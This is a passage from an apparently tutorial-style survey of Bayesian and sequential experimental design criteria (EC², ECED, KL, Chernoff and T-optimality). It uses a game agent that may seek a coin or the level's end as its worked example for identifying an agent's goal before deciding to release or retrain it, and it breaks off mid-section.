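When an agent's policy is stochastic, no test result rules out a hypothesis for certain, so EC² has no edges to cut. Golovin, Krause and Ray handle this by splitting each goal into deterministic variants, one for every pattern of outcomes the agent could produce across all the tests. All variants of one goal form a class. If the full set of tests can't identify the goal, the classes instead group the patterns that would lead to the same decision. EC² then aims for the decision the investigator would have made after running every test, which may still be wrong.

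The guarantee is weak when every test has its own noise. With four equally probable goals and thirty tests that each go against the goal's prediction one time in ten, the least probable combination of goal and results has a probability of 0.25 × 0.1³⁰. Even under the original formula, the guarantee then limits the cost only to 142 times that of the best plan. But an investigator with only thirty tests of equal cost can't spend more than thirty times the cost of the best plan anyway.

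This approach also assumes that repeating a test gives the same outcome, as with the coin-seekers, which either always or never collect the coin. If the runs are independent, the investigator can repeat a noisy test until the result is almost certain, then treat that result as noise-free. For test B, the majority result of nine runs is wrong less than once in a thousand times. *Greedy Approximation Algorithms for Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2021) builds a method on such repetition.

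Golovin, Krause and Ray propose a shortcut, EffECXtive, for cases with too many variants to list. The investigator uses her current beliefs about the goals to calculate 1 − Σ P(h)², the chance that two independent draws from those beliefs give different goals. She then runs the test that she expects to reduce this number most. Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, prove that this number lies between the probability of naming the wrong goal and twice that probability. At beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, the number is 0.18 and the probability of error is 0.1.

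Chen and colleagues also examined a more obvious way to adapt EC², multiplying each edge's weight by the probabilities its two hypotheses assigned to the observed outcome. They found that this favors pure noise. In their example, a coin flip unrelated to the hypotheses removes 0.18 of the edge weight, while a noiseless and informative test removes 0.112. Volume removal fails for the same reason, which is that every hypothesis loses weight when the outcome was hard to predict.

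Their own method, ECED, takes the probability of the observed outcome under a hypothesis and divides it by the probability of the most likely outcome under that hypothesis. A hypothesis therefore loses no weight when the agent does what the hypothesis predicted. ECED also subtracts an offset so that an uninformative test scores exactly zero. The table shows all these scores for the coin tests with equal priors. The scales differ, so only the order within a column matters.

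| Test | Information gain | Value of information | EffECXtive | Edges weighted by probability | ECED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two equivalent routes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.188 | 0 |
| B: coin and end on opposite sides | 0.531 | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.228 | 0.222 |
| C: coin slightly off the path | 0.029 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.190 | 0.083 |
| D: coin down a long detour | 0.169 | 0.15 | 0.088 | 0.101 | 0.007 |
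| E: coin on a high ledge | 0.057 | 0.07 | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.0006 |

EffECXtive ranks the tests in the same order as expected information gain. ECED wrongly scores C above D and E. In D and E, both goals have the same most likely outcome, and ECED gives little weight to evidence from an action that is unlikely under both.

Chen and colleagues' proof doesn't cover tests like D and E. It requires two possible outcomes and a noise rate that may vary between tests but not between hypotheses. Under those conditions, they prove that ECED reaches an error below δ in a number of tests of order

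(k/c)·[log(kn/δ)·log(n/δ)]²

n is the number of hypotheses, counting variants, and k is the number of tests that the best plan needs in the worst case. The factor c is (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the noise rate of the noisiest test available. If every test is as reliable as B, c is 0.64. Adding test C to the pool lowers c to 0.04 and makes the bound 16 times worse, even if the investigator never runs C.

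The comparison is also uneven, because k belongs to a plan with a much lower error rate than ECED has to reach. With 16 hypotheses and an error of 5%, the constants in the proof put that plan's error below one in a million. So the theorem shows that the number of runs needed grows slowly with the number of hypotheses, even when the investigator can't average out the noise, but it doesn't help the investigator decide how many runs to plan.

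### Four theories of risky choice

Golovin, Krause and Ray tested EffECXtive on four theories of how people choose between gambles. In expected value theory, people maximize their average payoff. In prospect theory, they weigh losses more than gains and distort probabilities. In the third theory, they weigh the average, spread and skewness of the payoffs, and the fourth has a single parameter for risk aversion. Each test offered two lotteries with payoffs of −10, 0 or 10 dollars, and the outcome was the lottery chosen. Golovin, Krause and Ray calculated the choice probabilities using the softmax rule with β = 1.

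The simulations drew the true theory 1,000 times, with the parameters fixed at standard values. EffECXtive recovered the right theory significantly more often than information gain, which in turn beat random choice. Uncertainty sampling, generalized binary search and value of information all did significantly worse than random. The coin tests suggest that these three did badly because uncertainty sampling and binary search favor pairs of lotteries that leave the simulated person nearly indifferent, and value of information is often zero for every available test.

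EffECXtive lost its lead when the theories' parameters were uncertain. Golovin, Krause and Ray allowed three values for each parameter, giving 58 versions of the four theories, and drew 500 samples. Both methods still beat random choice significantly, but information gain was marginally ahead of EffECXtive. EffECXtive's derivation assumes that the full set of tests would identify the theory, and Golovin, Krause and Ray suggest that the wider range of parameters may break that assumption. An investigator who is unsure of an agent's competence faces much the same problem.

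As in the robot simulations, all the simulated choices followed the softmax rule that the methods assumed. At the parameter value used, one theory's formula takes the logarithm of each payoff, which is undefined for a payoff of 0 or a loss of 10 dollars, so the simulations must have used an adjusted version of the formula.

Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with six theories and about 16,000 possible tests. Over 1,000 trials, ECED and the version of EC² that favors noise performed similarly, and uncertainty sampling was much worse. In their other task, learning preferences from pairwise comparisons, the noise-favoring version did badly and ECED beat every alternative.

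Golovin, Krause and Ray also ran EffECXtive live with 11 people, who each answered 30 questions and received the payoff from one of them, picked at random. They write that expected value theory best described "7 out of 10", but the share should be 7 out of 11, because they also count two people under prospect theory and one under each of the other theories. Nobody knew beforehand which theory was true of each person, so the live experiment can't show how often EffECXtive identified the right one.

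## Which divergence between predicted actions to use

To score a test, an investigator has to measure how much the rival goals' predicted actions differ. The Box–Hill bound scored the long detour of test D above test B, while the exact information gain put B well ahead. They disagree because they use different divergences, which are measures of how much two probability distributions differ.

### What each divergence measures

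Total variation is half the sum, over all actions, of the absolute difference between the two goals' probabilities. With only two actions, it equals the absolute difference for either action, so test B scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If both goals are equally probable and both mistakes are equally bad, the chance of naming the wrong goal after one run is (1 − total variation)/2. This is 10% for B, 35% for D and 40% for C.

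The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the expected information gain from one run when both goals are equally probable, so it can't exceed 1 bit.

Chernoff information describes what happens when the investigator runs the same test many times:

C = max over γ from 0 to 1 of −log₂ Σ P(o)^γ · Q(o)^(1−γ)

After n runs, the probability of naming the wrong goal is at most 2^(−nC), and for large n it shrinks at about that rate. For B, the sum is smallest at γ = 0.5, where it equals 0.6, so each further run multiplies the error probability by about 0.6. For D, the factor is about 0.78.

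KL divergence measures how fast evidence builds up against a false rival, and it has two values, one for each goal that may be true. All figures below except total variation are in bits.

| Test | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Chernoff information | KL if H1 (coin) is true | KL if H2 (right-hand end) is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: coin and end on opposite sides | 0.80 | 0.531 | 0.737 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
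| C: coin slightly off the path | 0.20 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| D: coin down a long detour | 0.30 | 0.169 | 0.366 | 5.10 | 0.51 |
| E: coin on a high ledge | 0.14 | 0.057 | 0.068 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

Only total variation ranks C above E. The error rates in the last section showed that this ranking is correct for a single run but not for thirty.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence also gives a rough estimate of how many runs are needed. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* that log₂(1/ε) divided by the divergence is always enough runs to reduce the error to ε. For an error of one in a thousand, this gives 19 runs of B and 344 of C. Only 9 and about 230 are actually needed, so the formula overestimates but gives the right scale.

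Their second result, for an investigator who names a goal after each run and then takes a majority vote, doesn't hold for tests like D. The proof assumes that a single-run verdict is equally likely to be wrong under either goal, but a coin-seeker skips the detour 70% of the time, so most of its runs produce the verdict "end-seeker". By the formula, the error is at most 5% after 211 runs of D, but the vote would misidentify almost every coin-seeker. The investigator should add up the evidence from each run instead of counting verdicts.

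The case for D is based on KL divergence. Reaching odds of a million to one takes about 20 bits of evidence. Dividing 20 by the average evidence per run gives about 4 runs of D against 8 of B if the agent is a coin-seeker, and about 39 against 8 if it is an end-seeker. For a coin-seeker, D saves fewer runs than this estimate suggests, because its evidence comes mainly from occasional detours. One detour is worth 18.2 bits, just short of the target, so the investigator has to wait for a second. On average she needs 6.7 runs of D or 8.8 of B.

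KL divergence also has a meaning for investigators who fear one mistake much more than the other. *Optimal Inference for Distributed Detection* (2016) cites the Chernoff–Stein lemma, under which KL divergence is the fastest rate at which one kind of error can shrink when the rate of the other kind is held fixed. Suppose an investigator runs either D or B nine times and wants above all to avoid releasing an end-seeker. With D she releases the agent after at least two detours, and with B after at least eight trips to the coin. These rules reject 20% of coin-seekers with D and 23% with B. They release an end-seeker about 4 times in 100 billion with D and 8 times in 100 million with B.

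### A probability nobody has measured

D's advantage depends on the guess that an end-seeker takes the detour once in a million runs. If the true rate is one in a hundred, an end-seeker passes the nine-run check on D about 3 times in a thousand, roughly 40,000 times as often as on B. The next table shows how each measure of test D changes with this guess.

| Probability that an end-seeker takes the detour | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Chernoff information | KL if H1 is true | KL if H2 is true |
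|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.290 | 0.141 | 0.183 | 1.12 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 0.299 | 0.165 | 0.264 | 2.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.000001 | 0.300 | 0.169 | 0.366 | 5.10 | 0.51 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.300 | 0.169 | 0.407 | 8.09 | 0.51 |

Only the KL divergence with H1 true grows without limit, and it is infinite if the investigator enters a probability of zero. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) assumes that every KL divergence between hypotheses is finite when it derives limits for procedures of this kind. An investigator can meet that assumption by entering a small number instead of zero, but that number then determines the score.

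The softmax rule easily produces such small probabilities. With two options whose values differ by 1, an inverse temperature of 4.6 gives the worse option a probability of 0.01, and an inverse temperature of 13.8 gives it one in a million. Two agents with these settings would look alike over a few dozen runs.

D scores higher than B on KL divergence only if an end-seeker takes the detour less often than about once in 2,700 runs. To be 95% confident of that, the investigator would have to watch a known end-seeker for about 8,000 runs without seeing a detour. If she can't do that, it would be safer to recompute the score with 0.01 in place of the guess, which gives B 2.54 and D 1.12.

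### Chernoff's procedure

In 1959 the statistician Herman Chernoff proposed a procedure that uses whichever direction of KL divergence the data currently favor:

1. Find the hypothesis that makes all the results so far most probable, and treat it as true.
2. For each available test, calculate the KL divergence from that hypothesis to every rival that would call for a different decision.
3. Choose the test, or the random mixture of tests, for which the smallest of these divergences is largest.
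4. Stop when the leading hypothesis is 1/c times as likely as its best rival, where c is the cost of a run.

Step 3 treats the choice as a game in which the investigator picks a test and nature picks the rival goal that the test separates worst. The value of the game is the rate at which evidence builds up against the rival that is hardest to rule out.

Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, explains that the procedure is optimal in the following sense. As the penalty for each run becomes very small, another procedure can do substantially better under one hypothesis only by doing worse by an order of magnitude under another. The limits in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* imply that, with the coin tests, any procedure that errs at most once in a thousand needs an average of at least 3.9 runs on an end-seeker and 1.95 on a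 coin-seeker. Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, extended Chernoff's result beyond finite lists of hypotheses. But Chernoff warns that the theory breaks down where two groups of hypotheses touch. This would happen if an investigator asked whether an agent values the coin slightly more or slightly less than the end, because the KL divergence shrinks to zero at the dividing line.

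With only H1 and H2 on the list, Chernoff's rule selects D while the coin-seeker leads and B while the end-seeker leads. Switching is sensible, but it can make a misleading early result slow to correct. Suppose the investigator starts with B and an end-seeker goes to the coin, which happens one time in ten. H1 now leads by 3.17 bits, so she switches to D. Each time the agent ignores the detour, the evidence moves only 0.51 bits toward H2, so she has to run D seven times before H2 takes the lead and she returns to B. Two more runs of B would usually have put H2 ahead.

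Chernoff acknowledges this weakness in his procedure, which gives an estimate based on a few observations as much weight as one based on many. One possible remedy is to weight the two directions by current beliefs. *Policy Design for Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing using Deep Learning* (2018) describes a rule of this kind, called extrinsic Jensen–Shannon divergence, which picks the test with the largest expected one-step gain in confidence. With two goals, that gain is the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions, each multiplied by the probability that its goal is true. The investigator would run D while she gives the coin-seeker a probability above 0.44, and B otherwise. This rule would not have helped after the unlucky run of B, because she would still have switched to D and needed seven runs of it before returning to B. Exact information gain would have kept her on B, which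 at that point scores 0.21 bits against 0.05 for D.

### Chernoff against Box and Hill

Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, compared the two approaches by simulation. In their simplest problem, one of several coins has a different chance of heads from the others. The experimenter knows both probabilities and has to find the odd coin by tossing one coin at a time. An investigator would face the same problem if an agent wanted one of several objects and each test offered it one of them.

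Tossing the suspected coin gives evidence against every rival at once, while tossing another coin gives evidence against only one rival, though that evidence is sometimes much stronger. When it is, Chernoff's rule picks one of the other coins at random. With more than two coins, Box–Hill always tosses the suspected one.

For one set of three coins, the theory for very long experiments predicted that Box–Hill would be 80% as efficient as Chernoff's rule. But in 100 simulations of each, Box–Hill needed 140 tosses on average and Chernoff's rule needed 201. Its random choice of coins wastes many tosses on rivals that earlier tosses have nearly ruled out. Meeter and colleagues modified Chernoff's rule to toss the coin of the strongest remaining rival, which reduced its average to 115.

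In their second problem, the experimenter knew the three populations' means but not which mean belonged to which population, and had to find out by drawing from one population at a time. Chernoff's game sometimes has several equally good solutions for this problem, and the modified rule picks one that also gives reasonable evidence against the rivals that are easier to rule out.

| Problem | Chernoff's rule | Modified Chernoff rule | Box–Hill |
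|---|---|---|---|
| Odd coin among three | 201 | 115 | 140 |
| Three populations, unequal gaps between means | 229 | 190 | 191 |
| Three populations, equal gaps | 1,084 | not needed | 918 |

Each figure is the average number of observations until one hypothesis was 99 times as likely as its best rival. None of the 700 simulations of the coin problem ended with the wrong coin, and about 1% of simulations of the second problem ended with the wrong arrangement.

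Meeter and colleagues also ran a version in which both methods toss the same coins, and compared it with tossing coins at random. The odd coin had a 45% chance of heads and the others 50%. With three coins, the designed tests took 1,518 tosses and the random ones took 2,695. With twelve coins, the designed tests took 6,060 and the random ones 24,206. The asymptotic theory predicts about 918 tosses whatever the number of coins, because it includes only the tosses needed to build evidence against the nearest rival once the right coin leads. The remaining tosses went into getting the right coin into the lead, and their share grew with the number of coins.

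In a third problem, the methods had to tell an exponential curve from polynomials, and the experimenter re-estimated the unknown parameters after each observation. Starting from twenty observations, Chernoff's rule chose the wrong model in 23 of 400 simulations and Box–Hill in 10. Half of these simulations required odds of 9,999 to 1 before stopping, but 11 of the 23 errors under Chernoff's rule occurred in that half, so a strict stopping rule offers little protection when the probabilities it uses are estimates.

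Meeter and colleagues suggest that Box–Hill did well because it doesn't commit to one strategy until one hypothesis is clearly ahead. They recommend using early runs to find the most promising hypotheses, then switching to a rule like Chernoff's. Chernoff agrees that his procedure can concentrate on uninformative experiments at the start, though he finds Lindley's exact information gain more reasonable than the Box–Hill approximation. The comparison supports hedging between the two directions of KL divergence in early runs, but not adding them on a test like D, because none of the three problems included an outcome whose near-zero probability was a guess.

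### Matching the measure to the final test

Jones and Meng (2019), in *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design*, look for a measure that gives the same value whichever hypothesis is true, so that the investigator doesn't have to guess which is true before choosing a test. Their preferred measure is the share of its prior probability that a false hypothesis loses on average. With equal priors, test B scores 0.64, D 0.18, E 0.07 and C 0.04. For D, the false goal loses an average of 18% of its probability whether the agent is a coin-seeker or an end-seeker, while the KL divergence is ten times as large in one case as in the other. These scores are exactly twice those of EffECXtive, so the criterion based on test information and the one based on decisions rank the tests the same way here.

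Jones and Meng then judge designs by the power of the likelihood-ratio test run at the end. In one example, the experiment has to distinguish two similar curves for the probability of a "yes" answer, using 100 observations at each of five settings. Evenly spaced settings gave an average power of 0.07, barely above the test's false-alarm rate of 0.05. The best design reached 0.44. Designs based on KL divergence and designs based on their preferred measure both came close to that, even though only their preferred measure has an upper limit.

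Jones and Meng compared the two measures for an experimenter who already had five observations and needed five more, choosing between an evenly spread design and one clustered where the curves seemed to differ most. Their preferred measure gave almost as much power as KL divergence but led to the spread design far more often, usually when the data so far did not favor the true hypothesis. The spread design is the more cautious choice, so their measure is useful to an investigator whose list of goals may be incomplete.

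### How many runs, and what a mistake costs

Chernoff's stopping rule compares the cost of a run with that of a wrong decision only implicitly, and he notes that c should be the ratio of the first to the second. If a run costs $100 and a wrong decision $100,000, c is 0.001 and the investigator should collect about 10 bits of evidence. That takes an average of 3.3 runs of D or 5 of B if the agent is a coin-seeker, and about 20 runs of D or 5 of B if it is an end-seeker.

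The number of runs and the losses from wrong decisions can also reverse the ranking. Suppose releasing an end-seeker carries a loss of 10, retraining a coin-seeker carries a loss of 1, and both goals are equally probable. Without any test, the investigator should retrain the agent, at an expected loss of 0.5. One run of B doesn't change this, because even if the agent goes to the coin, the expected loss is 1 for releasing it and 0.9 for retraining it. One run of D cuts the expected loss to 0.35, because she can safely release an agent that takes the detour.

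This advantage doesn't depend on the one-in-a-million guess. D stays useful as long as an end-seeker takes the detour less than 3% of the time, and about 100 runs with a known end-seeker could establish that. With two runs the ranking reverses again, with an expected loss of 0.145 for B and 0.245 for D.

None of the divergences accounts for how bad each mistake would be. When there are only a few runs and a few possible actions, the investigator can list every possible series of outcomes and calculate the expected loss of each plan. For longer series, a divergence is a shortcut. Chernoff information suits a fixed number of runs of one test when the two mistakes are about equally bad. KL divergence suits a long series in which one mistake is much worse than the other, if the investigator has measured the small probabilities it depends on.

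## Criteria that need a prior and criteria that do not

The expected information gain scores so far assume that the investigator considers both goals equally likely. If she has already watched many similar agents run past coins, she may start out 99% sure that this one is an end-seeker. That changes the scores a great deal, even though the action probabilities in each test stay the same.

### How the prior over goals changes the scores

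At 99% confidence, her uncertainty is only 0.081 bits, so she can expect to gain no more than that from any test. In test B, she expects the agent to go to the coin on 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 10.8% of runs. The outcome has an entropy of 0.494 bits, of which 0.469 bits come from the agent's own randomness, so the expected information gain is 0.025 bits.

| Prior probability of H2 (right-hand end) | Gain from test B | Gain from test D |
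|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.169 |
| 0.99 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| 0.999 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 |

A confident prior shrinks the expected information gain of every test, and an investigator who weighs gains against the cost of a run may decide not to test at all. It can also change the ranking of the tests. B's gain is three times D's at even odds, but the lead is almost gone when P(H2) is 0.99, and D moves ahead above about 0.9965. When H1 is very improbable, the gain is approximately P(H1)·D(P₁‖P₂), and that divergence is 5.10 bits for D and 2.54 for B. An investigator who is almost sure of H2 can learn much only by finding out that she is wrong, and a single detour in D would show her that. This reversal depends on the one-in-a-million guess, and if that guess is replaced with 0.01, B stays ahead at every prior.

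Rankings can change near even odds too. Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, describe two blood tests for a condition. The first almost never misses the condition but gives a false positive for half of the patients without it. The second is wrong 18.4% of the time, whether or not the patient has the condition. If half of patients have the condition, each test has an expected information gain of 0.31 bits. The first test is better if the condition is more common than that, and worse if it is rarer. They suggest that a cautious doctor should use the second, because for priors between 40% and 60% its gain falls only to 0.30 bits, while the first test's falls to 0.28.

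Robust expected information gain scores a test by its lowest gain over all priors within a chosen KL divergence of the original. This minimum is generally hard to find because the gain is concave in the prior, so the criterion replaces the gain with its tangent at the original prior. With two goals, the approximation is unnecessary, because a concave function on an interval reaches its minimum at one of the ends. If P(H1) may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the lowest gain is 0.512 bits for test B and 0.151 bits for test D. If it may lie anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99, the lowest gains are 0.025 and 0.005 bits. B is the cautious choice in both cases.

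### A wrong prior inside a hypothesis

The probabilities assigned to the goals form one prior. If a goal leaves something about the agent's behavior open, the investigator needs a second prior over that unknown, and errors in the second prior can do more damage than errors in the first.

In the jumping levels, a coin-seeker jumps 80% of the time under a coin and 20% of the time with nothing overhead, while a right-mover jumps at some rate q everywhere. Suppose the investigator is sure that q is 0.2, but the agent is a right-mover that jumps 70% of the time. She runs ten levels with a coin overhead and sees seven jumps. By her calculation, the odds are 256 to 1 that the agent is a coin-seeker. She will never choose the level with nothing overhead, because both hypotheses predict 20% there, so the expected gain is zero. Yet the agent would jump 70% of the time on that level, which would contradict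 both hypotheses.

If she had considered every q equally likely, the same seven jumps would have given odds of only 2.2 to 1. She would also have revised her estimate of a right-mover's jump rate to 67%, which would have made "nothing overhead" the most informative level to run next.

Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2023), in *Knowing what to know*, studied the effect of a wrong prior in simulated psychology experiments. They used adaptive design optimization, which picks each question by expected information gain and updates the beliefs after each answer. In the first simulations, the model was known and the task was to estimate a test-taker's ability from 31 questions, with 1,000 simulated experiments per condition. Adaptive design with a wrong prior produced a better final estimate than a fixed set of questions with the right prior. In 1,600 simulated memory experiments, adaptive design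 beat a fixed schedule when both used the same prior, but a fixed schedule with the right prior generally beat adaptive design with a misleading one.

The results were worse when the experimenter had to choose between two models of forgetting. In one, the chance of recalling an item after x seconds is a(x + 1)^(−b), and in the other it is a·e^(−bx). Sloman and colleagues gave the two models equal priors, which was correct, and compared two neutral priors on a and b. The first makes all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the second spreads the predicted recall rates as widely as possible. For the exponential model, the average b is 0.5 under the first prior and about 0.012 under the second. After ten seconds, a person with b = 0.5 keeps less than 1% of their initial chance of recall, while a person with b = 0.012 keeps about 88%.

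In 800 experiments, Sloman and colleagues drew the simulated people from one of two priors and gave the experimenter the other. Whichever prior the experimenter had, the posterior favored the wrong model at first, and the error was larger with adaptive design than with a fixed schedule. An adaptive experimenter chooses the questions on which the models' predictions differ most, even when those predictions are wrong. Sloman and colleagues note that the same applies whenever an unknown affects behavior but isn't what the experimenter wants to learn.

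The posterior recovered faster when the experimenter considered all parameter values equally likely, but the simulated people also differed, so the simulations can't show whether the flat prior was the reason. Sloman and colleagues also tried Borth's total-entropy criterion, which rewards learning about parameters as well as models, and found no consistent advantage. They point to an earlier study of how people value delayed rewards, in which three quarters of each experiment was used to estimate parameters before comparing models. That took 80 trials per person, more than many investigators can run. Their least demanding recommendation is to simulate the whole experiment beforehand with several populations and check that it still identifies the right model.

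### Do T-optimality and KL-optimality avoid the prior?

T-optimality and KL-optimality don't require probabilities for the goals or for the rival's parameters, but the investigator must fix the parameters of the hypothesis she treats as true. Statisticians call the resulting designs locally optimal. Fixing the parameters works like using a prior with all its weight on a single point, which is a stronger assumption than a spread-out prior.

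Fixing the true goal is also a strong assumption. If the agent is assumed to be a coin-seeker and neither model has adjustable parameters, KL-optimality ranks tests by D(P₁‖P₂). Expected information gain gives the same ranking only when the investigator is almost certain that the agent is an end-seeker.

In *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs*, Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2013) measured how much efficiency a design loses when it assumes the wrong parameter value. They compared the Michaelis–Menten model with the EMAX model, which adds a constant baseline to the same curve. If the assumed baseline is −1/2, the T-optimal design puts 62% of the runs at the lowest setting and 4.5% at the highest. If it is −1, those shares are 17% and 34%. They then tested designs that assumed a baseline of −1/4 when the true value was −1. Efficiency stayed above 50% for some values of another parameter, but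 it was below 15% over a wide range, so an experimenter would need more than six times as many runs as with the right design.

Statisticians have proposed three main remedies. The simplest, which Atkinson and Fedorov already suggested in 1975, is Bayesian T-optimality. The investigator lists possible parameter values λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the true hypothesis, gives them probabilities τ₁, τ₂ and so on, and averages the T-scores:

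T_B(ξ) = Σₖ τₖ · min over θ of Σᵢ wᵢ·[f₁(xᵢ, λₖ) − f₂(xᵢ, θ)]²

Each parameter value listed in the prior needs its own refit of the rival, so the computation grows quickly. In *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (Dette, Melas and Guchenko, 2015), comparing four dose-response models, one of which has 81 possible parameter settings, requires 246 refits per design. An older algorithm failed on this problem, while the paper's algorithm took less than eight seconds. The optimal design uses four doses with no parameter uncertainty and six with the widest prior tested.

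Bayesian KL-optimality, from Tommasi and López-Fidalgo, also averages over which hypothesis is true:

KL_B(ξ) = π₁·E[KL₁₂(ξ)] + π₂·E[KL₂₁(ξ)]

KL₁₂(ξ) is the KL-score when H1 is treated as true, and KL₂₁(ξ) is the score when H2 is treated as true. Each expectation is taken over the parameters of the hypothesis treated as true. *Efficient computation of Bayesian optimal discriminating designs* (Dette, Guchenko and Melas, 2015) extends the formula to more than two models, with a weight for each pair.

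For the coin tests at even odds, this gives 2.81 bits for D and 2.54 for B. With a probability of 0.99 on the end-seeker, D drops to 0.56 and B stays at 2.54. D drops because it builds up evidence slowly if the agent is an end-seeker. Confidence in the end-seeker therefore counts against D here, although it helps D under expected information gain.

Tommasi and López-Fidalgo also give a standardized version, because the two divergences can differ greatly in size. If we divide each divergence by the highest value any coin test reaches in that direction, the average at even odds is 0.75 for B and 0.60 for D, so B ranks first.

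Standardized max-min T-optimality needs only a set Λ of possible parameter values, without probabilities:

V(ξ) = min over λ in Λ of T(ξ, λ) / R(λ)

R(λ) is the best T-score any design could achieve if λ were the true value, so V(ξ) is the design's lowest efficiency over the set of λ values. Maximizing V(ξ) guards against unknown parameters within one comparison, but not against the hardest pair on a longer list of goals. For linear models where the larger has s extra terms, Dette and colleagues prove that the max-min design is at least 1/s efficient for every value in the set. With two extra terms, an experimenter therefore needs at most twice as many runs as with the design that is optimal for the true λ. In the Michaelis–Menten example, the max-min design did substantially better than the locally optimal one.

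Under certain regularity conditions, the max-min design is also Bayesian T-optimal for some prior, so an investigator who uses it in effect adopts that prior. The choice of Λ also matters. Dette and colleagues simulated tests of a constant against a quadratic curve whose ratio of linear to quadratic coefficient was 1/2. A Bayesian design for ratios between −1 and 1 gave a more powerful test than one for ratios between −3 and 3, and both beat an evenly spaced design. Vague assumptions reduce power somewhat, but much less than a wrong point value can.

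### Allowing for errors in the action probabilities

Go and Isaac treat the probabilities of the outcomes under each hypothesis as certain. For an investigator of goals, those are often the least reliable numbers. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, allow an imaginary opponent to change both the prior and the outcome probabilities, within a limited KL divergence from the investigator's model, so as to make her test as uninformative as possible. For a list of goals, her worst-case score works out to:

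I_α = α/(α − 1) · log₂ Σₒ [Σᵢ πᵢ·P(o | Hᵢ)^α]^(1/α)

The parameter α lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the opponent gets more freedom. The score approaches ordinary information gain as α approaches 1, and it approaches 0 for every test as α approaches 0. At α = 0.5 and even odds, B scores 0.322 and D scores 0.122.

With two goals and α = 0.5, the sum over outcomes simplifies to 1 − 2π₁π₂·(1 − Σₒ√(P₁(o)·P₂(o))). The prior enters only through π₁π₂, which is the same for every test, so test B ranks above test D however confident the investigator is. She also has to update more cautiously, raising the outcome's probability under each goal to the power α before multiplying it by that goal's prior. After one trip to the coin in test B, the posterior of H1 is 0.75 instead of 0.90.

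Choosing α still requires the experimenter to make assumptions. Abdulsamad and colleagues describe it as a prior modeling choice like any other. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces Bayes' rule with an update based on a loss function. It reports that this method performs about as well as the standard one when the model is right and tends to do better when the model is wrong. Abdulsamad and colleagues consider such methods practical but ad hoc.

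### How quickly the data outweigh the prior

The dispute over priors matters only if the prior still affects the answer after the last test. An investigator can calculate whether the prior over goals does. Suppose the agent is a coin-seeker, and the investigator runs test B and names whichever goal has the higher posterior. The table gives her chance of being right.

| Runs of test B | Prior for H2 of 0.5 | Prior for H2 of 0.99 | Prior for H2 of 0.999 |
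|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 97% | 73% | 0% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% | 59% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A confident prior determines the answer after one run but hardly matters after nine. A prior of 0.99 on the wrong goal is equivalent to 6.6 bits of evidence for that goal. Test B supplies 2.54 bits per run for the right goal, so offsetting the prior takes about three extra runs. Test C supplies only 0.12 bits per run and would need nearly sixty.

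More runs don't always correct a wrong prior over a goal's parameters. The investigator who was certain that q was 0.2 gains an average of 0.8 bits of evidence per run for the wrong goal under the coin, however many runs she does. If she allows for every q, each run with nothing overhead eventually gives her about 0.84 bits for the right goal. So before testing, she should simulate her planned number of runs with several priors over the goals and several true values of each unknown parameter, including values she thinks unlikely. If she would name the right goal in nearly all of these cases, she can use whichever criterion is easiest to compute. If the goal she names changes with the prior over goals, she needs more runs or stronger tests. If it changes with the parameters, she should use some of her early runs to measure them.

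## More than two goals: worst-case or average separation

With two goals, an investigator has one pair to separate. Three goals make three pairs and ten make 45, and a test that separates some pairs well may fail to separate others. She can score a test by how well it separates the pairs on average or by how well it separates the pair it separates least, and the two scores can favor different tests.

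### Two ways to combine the pairs

Atkinson and Fedorov extended T-optimality to longer lists of models in their second paper of 1975. They treated one model as true, say model 1, and scored a design ξ by the rival that comes closest to it:

M(ξ) = min over j of T₁ⱼ(ξ)

T₁ⱼ(ξ) is the T-score, or remaining misfit, of design ξ when model j is the rival. The max-min criterion chooses the design that maximizes the smallest of these misfits. Dette and colleagues applied the same idea to unknown parameter values.

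Braess and Dette argue in *Optimal discriminating designs for several competing regression models* that it is often unclear which model to treat as true when none of them contains the others. They use a weighted sum over all the comparisons instead:

A(ξ) = Σ pᵢⱼ·Tᵢⱼ(ξ), summed over all i ≠ j

The weights pᵢⱼ add up to 1. Each pair appears twice, because either model may be the true one, so four models give 12 terms. For goals with fixed action probabilities, Tᵢⱼ is the squared difference between the two predictions, averaged over the planned runs, so Tᵢⱼ = Tⱼᵢ.

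### Three goals and three tests

Suppose an agent may want the coin, a gem or the right-hand end of the level, and the investigator considers the three equally likely. She can choose among three levels, and the probabilities are again invented.

| Test | Situation | Recorded behavior | Coin-seeker | Gem-seeker | End-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Coin on a side platform | Goes to the coin | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
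| Q | Coin on the left, end on the right, a gem on each side | Goes left | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| R | Gem on a side platform | Goes to the gem | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

P and R each have an expected information gain of 0.479 bits, and Q has 0.185. The next table gives the squared differences for each pair and the chance of naming the right goal after several runs.

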